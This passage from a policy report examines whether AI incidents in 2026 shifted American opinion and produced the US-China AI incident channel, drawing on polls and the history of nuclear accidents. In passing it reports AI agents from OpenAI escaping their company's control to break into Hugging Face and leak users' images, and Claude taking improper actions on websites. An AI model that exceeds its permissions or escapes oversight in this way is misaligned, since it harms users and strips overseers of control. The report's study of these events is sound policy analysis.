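If 30% of Americans had heard of the Hugging Face incident, and hearing about it moved them by 10 points, the national figure would rise by three points, too little for Quinnipiac's polls to detect. The incident would have had to move those who heard about it by about 16 points to show up in the polls. The 30% is a guess, and people who follow AI news are probably harder to move, since many already had a view. Still, the simplest reading of the evidence is that the chain from event to agreement failed at its second step, because too few people noticed what happened.

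Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies it tested, including one requiring AI laboratories to report worrying incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The account of Hugging Face made the danger more believable, but participants didn't need it to support the rules. "The Day After" seems to have had a similar effect in 1983, when viewers thought more about nuclear war but kept the same views on defence.

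The requirement to report incidents matters for relations with China too. A government can't warn a rival about an incident that a company has kept secret, so a channel for such warnings would depend on a domestic rule like this one. But another of the six was tighter controls on exports of AI chips, which Beijing would not regard as cooperation.

### Other reasons for Americans to worry about AI

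Even if fear had clearly risen between spring and autumn, the incidents would be only one of several possible causes. The most obvious alternative is that company leaders began asking for a slowdown. The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just as current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in favour of slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. A poll taken that week mostly measures the public's reaction to those warnings, and by then the Hugging Face disclosure was eight weeks old.

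People also worried about jobs and electricity costs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. AI data centres had become an election issue, and 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community, most of them citing electricity costs. In June, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* again found widespread fears about jobs, along with doubts about official policy. In Fox News polls, the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points over two years, to 63% in December 2025. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026) found that by May, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to regulate AI.

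Government action may also have affected the baseline. In June, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before release, and Anthropic had to withdraw two models over security concerns. Anyone who followed that news had heard warnings about AI and hacking before the Hugging Face incident. Part of the reaction may therefore have come before the event, which is the anticipation error described earlier.

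Other news may have eased some people's concerns. Shortly before Quinnipiac published its September poll, Trump and about twenty technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures, including independent evaluation of models. Trump also argued against slowing down, saying China would gain, and his supporters may have listened. In YouGov's July poll, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans did. The gap between the parties roughly doubled, as Zaller's account of elite cues would predict once a president takes a side. The figures come from different pollsters, though, so the comparison needs caution.

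All this makes the flat Quinnipiac figure harder to interpret. The incidents may have had no effect, or they may have raised fear a little while the president's reassurances lowered it.

### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly, and most also want the United States to keep up with or beat China. Poll results depend heavily on whether respondents have to choose between the two.

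| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 fast |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing AI development to reduce risk, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue |
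| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Safety, or staying ahead in innovation | 81% put safety first |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether it is important to keep competing with China | 69% important |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | How important competing with China is for the government | Slightly under half "extremely" or "very" |

The Quinnipiac figures on China and on innovation come from the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The same poll also asked about the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% wanted the present pace and 5% a faster one. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 76% put safety ahead of innovation and 12% put innovation first.

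Mentioning China changes how people answer questions about AI. In the Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they split over whether to accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. This seems to conflict with the Fox result, in which eight in ten respondents chose caution even though the question mentioned China. The Fox question described the fast option as a way to stay ahead, while the Politico question described the slow option as a way to fall behind. People generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so the Politico wording ought to produce more resistance to slowing down.

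CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The survey ran from 16 to 18 September and had a margin of error of 2.5 points. Both wishes could be met if China slowed down as well. Washington could pursue that by agreeing on limits with Beijing or by trying to hold China back, for instance by denying it chips.

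*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025. A majority supported both keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American firms less competitive, and a survey of 2,702 voters in April 2026 had a similar result. The second survey took place three months before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have created the preference for safety.

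Americans also disagree about who is ahead. From 22 to 28 June, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the United States or China had the more advanced AI and how important American leadership was. More than a third said China was ahead (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). Someone who thinks China already leads may hear "keep the lead" as "catch up", and the pollster can't tell from the answer which they want. Pew finished three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so repeating these questions would be a good way to test whether the incidents changed how people see the race.

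### Support for an agreement, in America and in China

Polls that name a particular AI agreement with China are rare. Engagious comes closest to one, by accident. Some of its conservative male participants worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of those who raised this worry, perhaps only a handful of people, supported a binding international agreement. Distrust of China led them towards an agreement, when one might have expected it to turn them against one.

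The University of Maryland tested support for a full proposal, a treaty banning the development of weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first read arguments on each side. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that it could give enemies an upper hand, and between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing. Overall, 74% favoured the treaty, with no significant difference between the political parties. Since 60% and 74% add up to 134%, at least 34% of respondents must have found arguments on both sides convincing. So a large part of the support came from people who had considered cheating by enemies and still wanted the treaty. However, the survey covered a ban on only one kind of weapon and did not name China as the partner.

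Expectations about China and AI were pessimistic well before July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) asked 1,330 citizens in February and March about the likely effect of AI on seven areas of life. The share expecting a positive effect was lowest for relations between the United States and China, at 5%. Voters can support an agreement that they expect to fail, as most supporters of the nuclear freeze did in the 1980s. Views of China itself had been warming, but the latest Chicago Council survey, which Kafura reports, ran from 10 to 21 July. It ended on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, so it is a useful baseline but can't show any effect of the disclosure.

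Two small experiments on Americans tried to raise support for cooperation. In one, 39 people answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. In the other, the crisis scenario mentioned earlier, 40 people played a president deciding whether to strike China after a Chinese AI breakthrough. Neither exercise changed attitudes to cooperation significantly. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that no single country should control such an AI averaged above 6 in both experiments, and preference for a joint international project over a competitive race scored between 5.6 and 6.1.

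Those averages were already so high that they could hardly rise, so the lack of an effect would mean little even if the samples had not been tiny. The statement about sole control is also so easy to accept that people would probably agree with it about almost any powerful technology.

In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, a gap large enough to take seriously even in such a small sample. Yet the two groups' attitudes to cooperation were statistically indistinguishable. People can support cooperation in general and still choose to bomb the rival when they think it is about to win. This should worry advocates who rely on high baseline support for cooperation, because a real crisis would present roughly the same choice.

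People in China view AI much more favorably than Americans do. In a 2024 survey by the pollster Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Edelman Trust Barometer of 2025 found that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and wealthy than the population as a whole, but sampling alone can't explain a gap of 44 points. Despite this optimism, China was among the countries with the highest support for regulating AI in the seven-country survey described earlier.

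Public data on what Chinese people think of the United States are patchier. In 2016, when Pew still ran surveys in mainland China, 50% had a favourable view of the United States, and 45% called American power a major threat to their country. The survey predates a trade war and a pandemic. Respondents in China may also be careful about what they tell a stranger about politics, although they have less reason to be careful when the subject is chatbots.

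If these figures are roughly right, most Chinese people like AI and have reasons to distrust the United States. After an accident in an American laboratory, they could easily conclude that American companies are careless. That would increase support for demands on Washington, but not for limits on Chinese laboratories. An incident that harmed Chinese users of a Chinese system might change more minds, if Beijing let people hear of it.

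### How long an accident changes minds

The AI polls cover too few months to show how long a change in opinion would last. Nuclear power has a longer polling record, which includes the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when three reactors in Japan melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. The accident is a useful comparison because it was sudden, frightening and hard to blame on anything but the technology and its operators.

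By one measure, the Fukushima accident hardly changed American opinion of nuclear energy. Gallup asks every March whether people favour it. In 2011, days before the accident, 57% did, and the figure was the same a year later. Pew, which asked about promoting more use of nuclear power, found a drop that mostly reversed within a year. Support fell from 47% in October 2010 to 39% about a week after the accident, then recovered to 44% by March 2012. An annual poll timed like Gallup's would have missed that drop. Gallup's lowest figure, 44%, came in 2016, five years after Fukushima, when energy was cheap.

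Japan was different. Weeks after the accident, 44% of Japanese told Pew that their country should rely less on nuclear power. A year later, 70% said so. Evacuees still couldn't go home, and the government was arguing about whether to restart the reactors it had shut down, so the accident stayed in the news. In polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, opponents of restarting reactors outnumbered supporters until February 2023, when 51% were in favour and 42% against.

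Germany had no accident but made the largest change of policy. In June 2011 its parliament voted to close every nuclear plant by the end of 2022, less than a year after it had voted to let them run longer. The last three closed in April 2023. That month, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought closing them was wrong. As in Greece after 1999, the policy continued after public opinion had changed.

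People near an accident can change their minds for a decade, while people far away mostly return to their earlier views within a year. The Hugging Face accident was distant for nearly everybody, so judging by American opinion after Fukushima, any effect on the public would probably have mostly faded by the summer of 2027. The week-long blackout used as an example throughout this report would be closer to Japan's experience of Fukushima, but only for Americans.

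The comparison has limits. Nuclear power was more than fifty years old in 2011, and most people had made up their minds about it. Opinions on AI are newer and perhaps easier to change. A second AI incident is also much more likely to follow soon after the first than a second meltdown was.

### A survey that could settle the point

Because most of the Engagious participants hadn't heard of Hugging Face, the experiment on blame suggested earlier could start from a real incident. A third of the respondents would read what happened at Hugging Face, a third would read the same account, labelled as hypothetical, with a Chinese laboratory in place of OpenAI, and the rest would read nothing. All of them would then answer questions about AI, China, an incident channel and, separately, a treaty limiting the most powerful systems in both countries.

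The researcher would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 altogether, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Participants should answer again after one month and after six months, since an effect that lasts only a week would matter much less for a treaty than for an incident channel. If three in ten dropped out, the survey would have to start with about 6,700 people. A parallel version in China would need a Chinese partner able to ask the questions.

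This experiment would measure how much an incident changes the opinions of people who hear about it, but not how many people hear about it. To measure that, a pollster would have to add two questions to a regular monthly survey, asking whether respondents had heard of the latest incident and whom they held responsible.

If people told about the Hugging Face incident became more afraid of AI but no more willing to accept a treaty, fear would not be leading to acceptance, and a larger incident with wider news coverage probably wouldn't change that. If they did become more willing, the effect of the Chinese version would show whether they stay willing when the rival is to blame.

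## What AI incidents have done to relations between the United States and China

American opinion of AI barely moved after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Less than ten weeks later, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel. It is doubtful that the incident frightened the two governments into this agreement, because they had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and American officials were considering an emergency channel at that time.

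### Talks in 2024, without an incident

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a White House technology official and the State Department's envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade because the Americans had sent technical experts and the Chinese had sent diplomats.

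That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before official talks resumed in 2026, counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. It required little of either government because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and they had to negotiate only when and where to announce it.

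The AI talks with China and the president's joint statement with its leader both came in the year when the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked in Pew's surveys. So a president could take both steps while voters thought very badly of China. Neither step followed a notable AI incident.

The Geneva talks did not outlast Biden's presidency. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report, quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and found the team largely uninterested.

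### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The administration became interested after Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. The company gave access to selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, so that they could strengthen their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart the talks.

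Shared alarm about Mythos had led the United States and China to quietly discuss an emergency channel by early May, before Trump's visit to Beijing, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. On 10 May a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it has in other areas. Fudan University, citing Reuters, says the United States wants the line in order to avoid accidental conflicts.

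Mythos had harmed nobody, so calling the announcement an incident is a stretch. It also fits the definition of a focusing event badly, because the danger had no particular location. But it made a larger danger credible to officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that both governments should care because Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and a model built in either country could do catastrophic harm anywhere. Supporters of the crisis argument want a warning shot to show that both countries share the danger in this way.

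CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports an interview that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave on 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful AI models away from "nonstate actors" such as criminals and terrorists. He said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead in AI, and doubted they would be happening if China had the same lead. Lawder, of Reuters, reports that Bessent also said the American lead had made Beijing interested in guardrails.

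The two governments' accounts of the summit differ on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI.

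Fear of a particular model among a fairly small number of officials explains the timing of the talks better than public opinion does. Americans had grown more worried about AI in the year before Mythos, but much of that worry was about jobs, and a White House trying to satisfy worried voters would probably have put the AI talks in its list of achievements.

### Restrictions in June

The same fear led Washington to restrict access to American models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the order on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users.

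The order wasn't aimed only at China, but it ruled out something a Chinese institution had asked for. Paul Triolo, an analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, called Chinese access to the strongest American models "politically radioactive". Within ten weeks of the Mythos announcement, the United States had both agreed to talk to China about dangerous models and tightened control of its own, so any argument that the announcement led to the talks applies equally to the restrictions.

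### From July to the Washington summit

On the day OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Reuters reported that the United States and China planned to hold AI talks in September. The dates weren't final, but the talks would come before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Governments don't arrange such a meeting in a day, so the plan must be older than OpenAI's disclosure. It may not be older than the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced a week earlier, and American officials could have learned privately who was behind it. The May agreement is older than both the break-in and the disclosure.

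The incident did not visibly improve relations that summer. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (30 July 2026) quotes a source familiar with the preparations, who complained of Chinese measures against American firms and said that "China's continued escalations will have consequences". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) lists other disputes. Washington was arguing over whether Chinese firms had built their models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and the administration restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba stopped its staff from using it.

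Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, also drew a hopeful lesson from the Hugging Face incident. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain OpenAI's agents, which Xiao took as a sign of how much cooperation matters when AI fails unexpectedly. This is a rare real example of help from a rival's side after an AI accident, but the model was free to download, so nobody in Beijing had to decide to help. Xiao proposed that the two governments begin by naming emergency contact points. The article appeared three weeks before the summit and directly links the incident to the need for a channel, but it is one scholar's argument, not evidence of what the negotiators were thinking.

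Meanwhile, American officials were talking about winning the AI race. On 9 September, Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won. Bessent was also due to lead the AI talks, which Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had described as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

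Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. They mainly discussed trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end, despite its headline. The American side seems to have cared more about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, and Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials discussed early warnings of potential threats.

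Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) summarises China's account of the talks, according to which Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. The White House published its results late on the 25th, and China's State Council followed on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts, which match closely. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American text sets the next exchange for "by November 2026", the Chinese one for "in November 2026". Both call it the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted New York as the first.

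Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it wasn't clear which events would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious about later American reports of what Xi had agreed to.

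Besides the AI items, the leaders extended a trade truce by two months, agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* calls the visit "short on breakthroughs" and mentions two pandas for an American zoo. The governments had been building institutions to manage the relationship since May, and an AI channel was a natural addition with or without an incident.

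### What the July incident can still explain

If the incident shaped the agreements, they should contain something that nobody had proposed before 21 July, but most of their main features date from before then.

| Feature | Earliest appearance in the public record | Before OpenAI's disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI | Beijing summit, May | Yes |
| Xi's visit to Washington in the autumn | White House fact sheet, May | Yes |
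| An emergency channel | Officials' comments, early May | Yes |
| Exchange of best practices | Bessent's interview, 14 May | Yes |
| AI "always under human control" | Xi's speech in Shanghai, July | Yes, by days |
| September date for the AI talks | Reuters report, 21 July | Same day |
| Alerts about a country's own models | Bessent's speech, 10 November | No |

The timing can be explained without an incident. The White House had announced in May that Xi would come in the autumn, and leaders who meet want something to announce. The content can be explained without one too. On 14 July, a week before the disclosure, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended that the two sides compare methods of testing models before release, and perhaps promise to contact each other when something urgent happened. Bessent offered roughly the same things in November.

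A change in Bessent's wording is the best textual evidence that the July incident had some influence, though it isn't strong evidence. In May he talked about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, a danger from outside the laboratories. By November he was describing a channel through which either nation could alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". That fits a case like Hugging Face, where a company's own agents escaped its control. But American officials already wanted to avoid accidental conflict in May, and Bessent may only have spelled out later what they meant then.

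A simple calculation shows why the May agreement matters so much. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the two governments would have agreed to a channel by the end of September without the July incident, and $p_1$ the chance with it. If the incident could only help, the probability that it made the difference, given that they did agree, is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose that the talks under way since May had already made agreement 60% likely and the incident raised this to 75%. The chance that the incident was decisive would then be 20%. If there had been no earlier talks and the incident had raised the likelihood of agreement from 10% to 25%, the same 15-point increase would make that chance 60%. These figures are invented, and a reader who thinks the channel was close to collapse in the tense weeks of late July could reasonably choose a much lower $p_0$, the probability of agreement without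 the incident.

The incident was also still in the news during the summit. When Fortune published Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), its second trending story was about OpenAI's agents leaking images from ChatGPT users. Leading figures in AI also issued public warnings in September, which would explain any late urgency at least as well.

### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

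On 10 November Bessent addressed the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The fullest account, Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), covers AI after tariffs, soybeans, coal and investment. Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned that the United States "should harbor no illusions" about its differences with China.

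Xinhua gave Chinese readers less detail. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but did not mention the testing of models or the alerts. Bessent does not refer to Hugging Face or any other real incident in any of these accounts, which is odd if an incident was the reason for the channel. He may have had diplomatic reasons, since the Hugging Face incident embarrassed an American company.

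Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they had been renting computing power. Two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, but the leaders met three days later as planned. By contrast, President Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying the SALT II arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A non-binding AI dialogue is evidently harder to disrupt than a treaty.

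### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked that AI remain under human control. The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that the two had reached a specific agreement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. In one version, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but might not break the second.

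No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, according to VOA. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called for joint work against AI's safety risks and for lasting human control, but there is no mention of military decisions. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. In 2024 both leaders affirmed the nuclear principle, whereas this time the US treasury secretary described what both leaders thought. He may well have been right, because Beijing had already accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons. But after the September disagreement about "super intelligence", his description isn't enough to establish the terms.

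Neither Mythos nor the Hugging Face break-in had anything to do with commanding armed forces, so it's hard to see how either could have led to this understanding. It looks much more like an extension of the 2024 statement. The understanding also didn't slow military plans that either side had announced. According to Frudd, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced a new command for autonomous warfare in a speech on 30 September.

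### Neither government wants to slow down

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year over China and said he wasn't looking to "open it up". In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Yet within days he was also talking about "joint guardrails" and telling Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value.

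A public opinion explanation is most plausible for this change of tone, because Trump's party had lost ground in the midterm elections earlier in November and most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down. But Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the changed political landscape had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. Trump had also praised reasonable rules and attacked global rules in the same week, so it is hard to say which remark the election would explain.

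Beijing hasn't offered to slow down either. Guo's statement in May mentioned both promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators agreed further American controls would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Chen quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University as hoping that Washington would distinguish between governing AI and containing China. Because the United States leads in AI, many in Beijing would see an American proposal to limit it as containment, while Trump would see a Chinese proposal as an attempt to catch up.

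The agreements therefore don't match what the public asked for. The two governments either ruled out a slowdown or never raised it, and they agreed on an incident channel that few pollsters had asked about.

The only new development so far in December is another planned meeting. Trump is expected to meet Xi privately at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek version of an Associated Press story.

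### Whether a policy window opened

The best evidence for a policy window is that the Trump team, which inherited an AI dialogue in January 2025 and let it lapse, revived the idea in the spring of 2026, within weeks of the Mythos announcement. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos supplied the problem, and the Geneva talks and existing crisis hotlines supplied a proposal that officials could take up quickly. The politics were also favourable, since the two leaders had just ended the worst of a trade war and wanted to show progress. Americans' warmer view of China may have slightly lowered the political risk of the meetings for Trump. All this supports the advocates of preparation and the claim that a warning short of catastrophe can bring rivals into talks.

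There are reasons to doubt that an AI scare brought about the talks. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in eight months, mainly because of trade, and needed results from each. The two governments had also discussed AI in 2024 without a scare. Bessent attributes the new talks to the American lead in AI, while Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Either explanation would make the talks part of the competition over AI. The governments also agreed to so little that they could have done so without a scare to remove political obstacles.

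The evidence suggests that a narrow window for talks and a channel opened in April and May. Mythos explains the change in Washington better than the calendar does, because the administration was already dealing with Beijing on trade when it had no interest in AI talks. Alarmed officials opened the window, and there is little sign that the public did. The July incident probably helped keep the channel on the agenda through a bad summer. Any window did not extend to limits on AI systems, which neither leader has been willing to discuss in public.

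### What would settle the question

The successive drafts of the September texts would be the most useful documents. If an American draft from May or June already contained the word "incidents", the word can't have come from the Hugging Face incident. If earlier drafts dealt only with criminals and terrorists, and the channel for incidents appeared in August, the case that the July incident influenced the texts would be much stronger. Bessent's briefing papers for the New York meeting would also help, particularly if they cited Hugging Face as an example. Chinese records would be harder to obtain but matter as much, since a scare in Washington doesn't explain why Beijing agreed.

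White House polling records would help show whether public opinion played a role in AI talks with China. An internal memo recommending the talks because voters wanted them would be good evidence that it did, and the absence of any such memo from an otherwise complete file would be good evidence that it did not.

How the two governments behave will give earlier answers. In October, soon after the summit, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken improper actions on real websites, and officials could say whether anyone told Beijing. If nobody did, that wouldn't prove much, because the company judged the effects minimal. A serious incident would be a fairer test, as would the first call that one side has a reason to ignore. Chen reports American complaints that China has often not answered calls on existing hotlines.

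The fate of the trade truce, whose extension runs out around 10 January 2027, will help show whether officials are meeting about AI because they fear the technology or because trade relations have improved. If the truce collapses and the AI talks continue, fear is probably the reason. If the talks stop too, they were mostly a by-product of better trade relations, and the Mythos and Hugging Face incidents did little to bring them about.

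## Whether preparation decides what a crisis produces

Officials could settle on an AI incident channel quickly in 2026 partly because they had older hotlines to copy. Almost everyone in the debate about crises recommends this kind of preparation, usually an agreement written in advance. Nuclear power is a good test of this advice. Three serious reactor accidents came under the same body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members included both Washington and Moscow, but only one led to treaties.

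### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted. The building held in nearly all the radiation, and nobody was physically injured. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended international conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping affected countries. The governments on the agency's board turned this down and chose guidelines instead.

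From 1981 to 1984 the United States tried to persuade other governments to negotiate a convention on emergency help, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many thought a treaty would intrude on their own regulation of reactors. The IAEA published non-binding guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout over much of Europe. On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for two treaties. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the two conventions, one requiring a country to give early warning of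 an accident and the other setting terms for emergency help. Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

The drafters had plenty to work from. The board told them to use the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. The IAEA Bulletin (1986) also reports that an expert committee began drafting model agreements on emergency help in 1965, and that the agency sent them to its members in 1967. But almost twenty years later, the agency's only such agreement with any of its members was still the one it had signed with four Nordic countries in 1963.

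The Fukushima accident in March 2011 received the same top rating on the international accident scale as Chernobyl. That spring the Diplomatic Courier described strong early momentum for reform, with French President Nicolas Sarkozy, soon to host a G8 summit, pressing for deep changes to the international safety rules. In September governments adopted a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the main nuclear safety treaty, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

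| Accident | Radiation harm abroad | Texts that already existed | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None of note | Model agreements that few had used | Guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Guidelines on reporting and assistance | Two binding conventions |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Very little | Both conventions and a 1994 safety treaty | Non-binding action plan |

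The IAEA existed in all three cases, so it can't explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. It probably does explain how quickly those treaties followed, because governments that distrusted each other didn't have to argue about where to meet or who would write the drafts.

Cross-border harm fits the pattern better. The United States could change its own rules to fix the faults that Three Mile Island exposed, but Sweden could only demand warning of accidents at Soviet reactors. However, Fukushima also differs from Chernobyl because the obvious agreements already existed by 2011, and Japan reported the accident on the day it began. An accident like Fukushima in 1986 might also have produced a convention, and three cases are too few to rule that out.

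After Chernobyl, Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards for reactors, with inspections. The United States and many others refused, saying that safety was a national responsibility and that binding standards would be set at the lowest level everyone would accept. The 1994 safety treaty set general duties, but its drafters left out the IAEA's detailed codes, partly because they feared freezing rules that would need to change. The worst reactor accident in history persuaded governments to promise warnings and help after an accident, but not to let outsiders dictate how they ran their reactors. An AI incident channel is like the promise of a warning, while a treaty limiting AI systems is much more like the reactor standards that many governments refused.

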